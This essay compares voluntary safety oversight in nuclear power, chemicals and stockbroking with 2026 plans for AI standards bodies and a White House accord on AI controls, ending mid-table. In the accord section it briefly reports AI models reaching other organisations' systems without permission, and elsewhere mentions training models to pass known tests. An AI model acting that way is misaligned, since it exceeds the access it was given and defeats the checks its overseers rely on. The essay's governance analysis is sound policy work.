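Older industries offer better evidence on whether voluntary oversight makes companies safer. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. American chemical companies adopted their code of conduct, Responsible Care, ten years later, after the Bhopal disaster. INPO inspects its members' plants, and a government regulator can close a plant it considers unsafe. Responsible Care began without outside inspections, and economists have compared its members with companies that stayed out.

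### How INPO inspects a plant

After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months after that recommendation, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and the chapter's figures describe INPO in about 2010.

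INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were on loan for that inspection only. This last group could not come from the company being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more weeks writing its report and discussing it with INPO's president. The team also watched the plant's operators do simulator exercises.

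INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5 but did not publish the grades. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

Operators also paid less to insure a plant against damage if it had a good grade. Their insurer, a mutual company called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required them to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and none had ever left. Federal law gives operators another reason to watch each other because, as Reddy explains in a comparison of AI and nuclear insurance, each must help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant.

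INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor, and its members paid according to how many reactors they owned. It could match the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't. It also hired many people from the US Navy's nuclear programme. INPO's former chief executive recalled in an article for the Naval Submarine League that around 1990, nine of its top eleven executives had served in that programme.

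### Peach Bottom

INPO owes much of its reputation for toughness to the case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. *Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as proof of INPO's "clout", relying heavily on Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of INPO. But INPO's own correspondence suggests a less flattering account.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's top executives. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, which improved to a 4 in October 1986. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered it to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The NRC had heard about this from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, and who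 had first complained to the company's managers without success. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described these events in a letter to the company's directors, which Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO had therefore known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, but the plant closed only after whistleblowers and the regulator acted. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the NRC's order to INPO's concerns, which seems to give INPO too much credit. It also describes a grade of 5 as triggering a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for 15 months after receiving one.

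INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987 INPO told a committee of the company's directors that the company's approach to managing nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC was also unimpressed, and in September its chairman rebuked the company's executives in what a spokesman called the "strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

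That December the company refused to let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation until Pate insisted. Employees and contractors had alleged that a whole control room crew was once asleep, and that operators played video games and had rubber band fights. In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate complained that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

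Pate's choice of readers shows that INPO's power came from the NRC. INPO could not close a reactor, but the NRC could, and it also decided when the plant would reopen. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) describes the penalties the NRC's staff proposed against both the company and the people on shift. INPO's criticism was much harder to ignore once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

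### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably contributed to both improvements, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants.

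People also disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private reviews, rather than federal authority. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite Rees, who instead emphasizes the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies that ignored INPO. The Peach Bottom case supports Rees, because three years of peer warnings did not change how the company was run. Embarrassment in front of other chief executives may still be enough to correct a plant whose INPO rating slips from 1 to 3.

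The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the grades are secret.

### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had pioneered. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

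The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any for this by the time of King and Lenox's study.

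Some members didn't meet even the easiest requirements. The programme obliged companies to make their environmental and safety policies public, so in 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 members' facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only about 19 answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced industry peer reviews in 1996, but these were not audits and did not look for regulatory violations.

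### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's pollution was above or below the level they estimated for a plant of its size and line of business.

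Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members continued at roughly their old pace. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no statistically significant effect. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The results are therefore good evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

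Companies choose whether to join, which complicates any such comparison. If the companies that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut, members will compare badly even if the programme helps them cut it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose a company joins because neighbours are complaining about its plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant then joins too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressured it. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes relative to that of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause.

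Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out three or four years of normal progress. The exact figure deserves some caution, but neither this study nor their earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found that membership reduced pollution on average. The draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee in most tests and increases of 7 to 9 percent in a few.

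### Why weak performers join

Adverse selection occurs when a scheme mainly attracts the participants it would least like to have. A careless company has more to gain from a respectable label, because it is more likely to face lawsuits and protests. If nobody checks its conduct, it can get the label without doing the work. In an example with invented figures, two companies consider joining a voluntary safety programme:

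| Millions of dollars a year | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the label | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of following the code | 1 | 10 |
| Net gain if nobody checks | 2 | 6, by ignoring the code |
| Net gain if members have to comply | 2 | −4 |

Without checks, both companies join and only the careful one follows the code. Once the public notices that members are no safer than anyone else, the label loses value. If it loses three-quarters of its value, it is worth only $0.75 million to the careful company. That company then does better to leave or to ignore the code too. The careless company still gains $1.5 million, so it stays.

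If inspectors always catch violations and members have to correct them, careless companies stay out and the label again identifies careful ones. The threat of expulsion alone would not keep careless companies out, because a company that expects to be caught after a year can still join and benefit from the label until then.

INPO's members needed the worst operators to join and improve, because excluding careless companies does not protect the others from the effects of a careless company's accident. Suppose closing its plant would cost the careless company $200 million, and following the code would cost it $10 million. If ignoring the code carries even a one in ten chance of closure, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company will follow the code. Operators could not practically leave INPO because of its link to the insurer, and the NRC made it expensive to stay without improving.

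King and Lenox found some evidence of adverse selection in Responsible Care. In 1990, companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. But well-known companies and large ones were also more likely to join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Later recruits were no dirtier than existing members. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

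Adverse selection alone can't explain why a company would pollute more after joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also lists moral hazard among the threats to such programmes. Moral hazard here means that a member makes less effort because the label protects it from criticism.

### The contrary finding on accidents

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

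This estimate depends heavily on the method. In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, more than the non-members' 1.12. The researchers concluded that members ran more dangerous plants and would have had 4.31 accidents without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. To separate the effect of membership from the type of company that joined, they used a law requiring companies to cut certain air pollutants. Companies with a lot of those pollutants had to clean up anyway, so joining cost them less, and the researchers argued that this had no direct effect on accidents. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, suggested that membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the true effect could be much smaller than 69 percent.

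Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why a programme could prevent accidents without reducing pollution. Accidents raise a company's insurance and legal costs, and workers have their own reasons to avoid them, so a chief executive who focuses more on safety can improve it a lot at little cost. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from it if the pollutant is legal. On this view, self-regulation works best when it draws companies' attention to steps that are already in their interest.

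Any benefit seems to have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. Non-members may have caught up, or the programme may have helped mainly in its early years.

### Outside certification

The industry answered its critics by adding outside checks. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Andrew King wrote for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report said his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

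Later studies found little sign of this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on members' emissions compared with non-members'. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect, particularly on accidents, which are rare.

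The results were probably disappointing partly because the auditors certified companies' management practices rather than their emissions. A plant could have an excellent system for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. King and Lenox had suggested that such programmes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders" who can investigate how individual companies perform. Auditors who check only procedures are outsiders, but they learn little about a company's pollution and accidents.

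### What AI developers share with each industry

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examine nuclear power and aviation for lessons that AI companies could use. They argue that voluntary safety programmes can play an important part in governing AI, and they address some of their recommendations to the Frontier Model Forum.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few in number, could all be damaged by an accident at one of them, and employ most of the people who understand the technology. The Frontier Model Forum also stays out of lobbying, as *Changing Business as Usual* recommended for an oil safety institute. The chemical association, by contrast, ran Responsible Care while continuing to protect its members from regulation.

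Government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, as King and Lenox note, so an engineer from one power company could inspect another's reactor without learning how to take its customers. *Changing Business as Usual* warned that oil companies might resist such inspections for fear of exposing trade secrets. AI developers would have even more to fear from a team that included a rival's researchers, so an AI version of INPO would probably need to hire its own full-time inspectors and match AI companies' salaries.

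AI developers also have no equivalent of the NRC. The NRC licenses every reactor and decides whether a closed one may restart, so a bad INPO report can have predictable consequences. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the US government can force a model offline, but officials had to improvise with a law about foreign nationals.

The history of electric utilities suggests how much government regulation matters. Utilities made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work, but they also opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power plants and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency backed off from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, though regulation might not have prevented the accident.

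Enforcement among AI developers is closer to that of Responsible Care in its early years. Developers largely set their own safety targets, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no penalty for a member that withholds information. They compete with one another, and antitrust law limits how far they can punish a rival. Their motive for organising is also similar to the chemical industry's. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerge in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

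Any voluntary body can have trouble recruiting newcomers, even INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but several nuclear startups were reluctant to join in April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). New AI developers could be just as reluctant to adopt rules that their established rivals wrote.

Researchers could discover Responsible Care's failure on pollution only because the law made every large plant report its toxic releases, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. King and Lenox warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably one of them, since developers don't publish counts of dangerous incidents that would let researchers compare members of the Frontier Model Forum with non-members. A voluntary AI safety programme could therefore be just as ineffective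 for years, and no one outside the companies would be able to show it.

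## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its model, FINRA

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("the Authority"), to set safety standards for frontier models. They took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. A government agency backs FINRA, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO, but the planned Authority would have no such backing.

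### How FINRA works

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, and members fund it through fees. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat their customers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most of them before they take effect.

Suppose a brokerage pushes retired customers to trade far more often than they need to, because it earns a commission on every trade. FINRA's examiners can inspect the firm's records, and the firm must hand over documents and answer questions. If they find violations, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to the SEC.

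Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because the law requires a brokerage to be a member to do business with the public. A chemical company that lost its membership of Responsible Care, by contrast, would still have had its factories and customers.

### FINRA's failures

Even with these powers, FINRA has often seemed reluctant to confront its members. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect, and whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

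Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. Suppose a hypothetical brokerage would spend $8 million a year on compliance, and neglecting it leads to a $20 million fine once every five years. The fines average $4 million a year, so the firm saves $4 million annually by breaking the rules. To deter it, FINRA would have to more than double the fine, catch the firm more than twice as often, or credibly threaten to expel it.

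FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. It gained the right to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label, based on customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may be inclined to find fault, but its count used public information that FINRA also had.

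These complaints are about a body with compulsory membership and a federal supervisor. A voluntary body that relies on funding from the companies it oversees would probably find it even harder to punish them.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He called on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the body's funding, so that it could afford top researchers and the computing power for large tests.

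In his essay, Hassabis calls for a board that "includes" independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he doesn't give them a majority. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further, describing a mostly independent board with winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, alongside people from industry and government.

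The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and update them regularly. Any model that met the thresholds would be subject to review, whether American or foreign, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. Developers would submit their frontier models before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

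Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, though Hassabis does not say who would decide that.

Hassabis wrote that developers would share models "up to 30 days before release". This sets a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before launch would comply. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

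The tests would also be weak at first because developers would help write them, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them. Hassabis recognises this problem and wants the body eventually to build its own secret tests.

He also expects developers to volunteer for the prestige, because being tested would show that they had reached the frontier. But a company would earn that distinction by building a powerful model, regardless of its safety test results, so careless developers could claim it too.

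The proposal was well received. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

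Kahn notes that even if review became compulsory for access to the American market, that rule would give foreign companies a reason to submit their models but would give none to a government building a model for its own army.

### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already proposed something stricter in his June essay, where he argued that the government should regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research, which could make the other dangers grow faster.

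If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and protect it against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

The two plans overlap more than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. The plans differ mainly over who can block a release, and when. If a test found that a new model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon, an agency could stop its release under Amodei's plan, and would have that power from the day the law took effect. In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could still release the model, although it would have to explain itself if the finding became public.

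Altman preferred an international approach. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

Hassabis's plan required the least from the federal government, so it was the easiest to start. But it still included federal oversight, which the companies did not get.

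### How the government dropped out

The Trump administration was interested at first. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the SEC. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create one, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

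Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly phoned Trump about the proposed regulator. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry, rather than government, would have run either model then under consideration. The draft order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of later reporting by The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

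The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Consensus was hard to reach because two of the industry's most powerful executives opposed the watchdog.

The three companies went ahead without the others. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, they had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. Altman reportedly told employees that they could not rely on the government to lead it.

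On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. But some of their representatives hoped for a relationship with the government later. Six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House that month.

### What the Authority would do

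According to Asianet Newsable, the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for the auditors who examine models and developers. It would also spell out what developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice.

The last task could be the most useful. A developer that promises "rigorous testing" can now count almost any testing as keeping that promise. If the Authority defined the phrase as a specific set of tests, run by outsiders on the final version of the model, anyone who knew how the model had been tested could tell whether the developer had kept its promise. Responsible Care's codes were too vague for that kind of check.

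The working group had not agreed on whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, already does some of this work, but some members thought it lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The centre receives only $10 million a year. Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large, and INPO's was nearly ten times as large in 2010. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

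If the Authority does the testing, developers will be paying the body that grades their models. If it leaves the testing to the federal centre, the work goes to an agency that is short of money and may be under political pressure. The Authority could run its own tests alongside the centre's and publish any disagreement between the two sets of results.

### Who might lead it

The companies' candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan, who left the government in June. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had not contacted everyone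 on their lists, so some of these people may not have known they were being considered.

The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal testing centre and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well but would have conflicts of interest. METR evaluates models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes would be advising on which auditors qualify while running an organisation that may want to become one. Few people understand how to test frontier models, and most of them have worked with the companies that build them, so the Authority would need firm rules on when an adviser must step aside.

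The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic, a founder of the Authority, would therefore have a large contract with a firm whose qualifications the Authority might have to judge.

As of early December 2026, the Authority does not appear to have opened. The companies do not seem to have published a charter, budget or member list, so the plan that leaked in September is still the best description of it.

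### FINRA's features, one by one

| Feature | FINRA | The Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, under federal law | No; the companies had not decided who could join |
| Funding from members | Yes | Probably, but the amounts are unknown |
| Written standards for members | Yes | Yes |
| Government approval of those standards | Yes, for most rules | No |
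| Examinations | Yes, by its own staff | Partly, through outside testers and auditors |
| Power to demand records | Yes | Not known |
| Fines | Yes | None announced |
| Expulsion that closes a business | Yes | No; an expelled developer could keep selling its models |
| Appeal to a government agency | Yes | No |

The Authority would clearly resemble FINRA only in having written standards, some form of examination, and probably the same source of funding. Everything that makes FINRA's standards hard to ignore is missing or unknown. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, likewise found that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

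### Would rivals have a say?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting" (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

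Rules can favour large companies even when they apply equally to everyone. Suppose taking a model through an assessment costs $10 million in staff and computing power. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 percent for a startup with revenue of $50 million.

Hassabis answers that weaker models would be exempt and that any organisation could join the frontier group by building a good enough model. The exemption would spare most startups the cost, but it would give them no influence over the rules they would face if they succeeded. The Authority would also decide where the threshold lies, so its founders could set it just low enough to cover a competitor that threatened them.

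According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but they could be covered later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first would make the Authority easier to start, but would also leave some powerful models unexamined and confirm the suspicion that three companies were writing rules for everyone else. Hassabis proposed in July that the board include representatives of open-source AI. Giving smaller developers seats as well would answer Gomez better than exempting them.

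### Standards without legal force

The political communication scholar David Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was criticising Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, but the argument applies at least as well to the Authority. If an auditor reported that a developer had ignored a standard, the developer could still release its model immediately.

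Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary restraint because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as he wrote in his September essay, quoted by The American Conservative.

The Authority's defenders can reply that somebody has to write the first standards, and that legislators could later make them compulsory. Large customers and insurers could also start enforcing the standards before Congress does. If hospitals and banks bought only models that had passed the Authority's tests, a developer that failed would lose money even if no law required the tests. Nuclear operators stay in INPO partly because their insurer requires it. But the companies have announced no such arrangement, and a developer with the best model on the market could probably find customers who didn't ask whether it had passed.

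According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

### The antitrust waiver

Competitors risk breaking antitrust law when they agree on standards, and the risk is much greater when they agree to slow down. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as permission for rival developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours.

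Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It cites Amodei, who wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver, and Altman, who said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

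A company that slows down on its own does not violate the Sherman Act, so the plaintiffs need to prove an agreement. Four chief executives publicly praising the same idea falls short of one. But the suit shows why a company's lawyers might object to its joining a body with the power to coordinate a slowdown.

Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust protection developers need. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also said the three companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

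Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* is more cautious. It warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel-like restriction on output. The law firm considers existing protections only partial, including those in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of some joint research.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Miller and Lehane are talking about safety work in general, while Holland & Knight is talking about slowing development. Companies can agree on how to test for biological risks and still compete on everything else, which they could not do if they agreed to postpone their next models. Most of the Authority's four planned tasks are closer to the agreement on testing.

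The request for a waiver still met strong opposition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers. In October the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

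Federal supervision would have eased this problem, because companies that slow down under a regulator's orders have a much better defence than companies that arrange it among themselves. Without a supervisor or a waiver, the Authority's safest course is to drop the power to coordinate a slowdown, which Hassabis wanted it to have. It could still publish a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, and each developer would have to decide on its own how to respond.

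## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a one-page statement that companies with frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. (Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Unlike the planned Authority, the accord has the president's backing, but it creates no new body or legal duty. In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out.

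### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, whose opposition reportedly helped defeat the administration's plan for an AI regulator, were also behind the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives signed. Administration officials helped shape the text.

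Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch but did not sign. Neither did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is unclear why. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter most, because both companies develop AI models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

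### The four layers

The accord asks each company for the following:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
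- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The clause about computer systems follows accidents at three of the companies that signed. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

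The later layers could help in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs beforehand but saw no need to stop the test. A separate team might have challenged that judgement, and a board committee could have overruled it if someone had told the committee in time. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

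The accord lets the internal team and the auditor report to the board, which would make it harder for managers to suppress such a warning. But it gives neither the power to stop a test or a release. National Law Review points out that the accord leaves open what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

The accord does not define "independent" either. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee could probably both qualify, despite the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so even directors with no other connection to the company would owe their seats to the person whose decisions they were reviewing.

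### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. The six companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. SpaceX took part because it now owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines, which remain voluntary.

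| Layer | What each company agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
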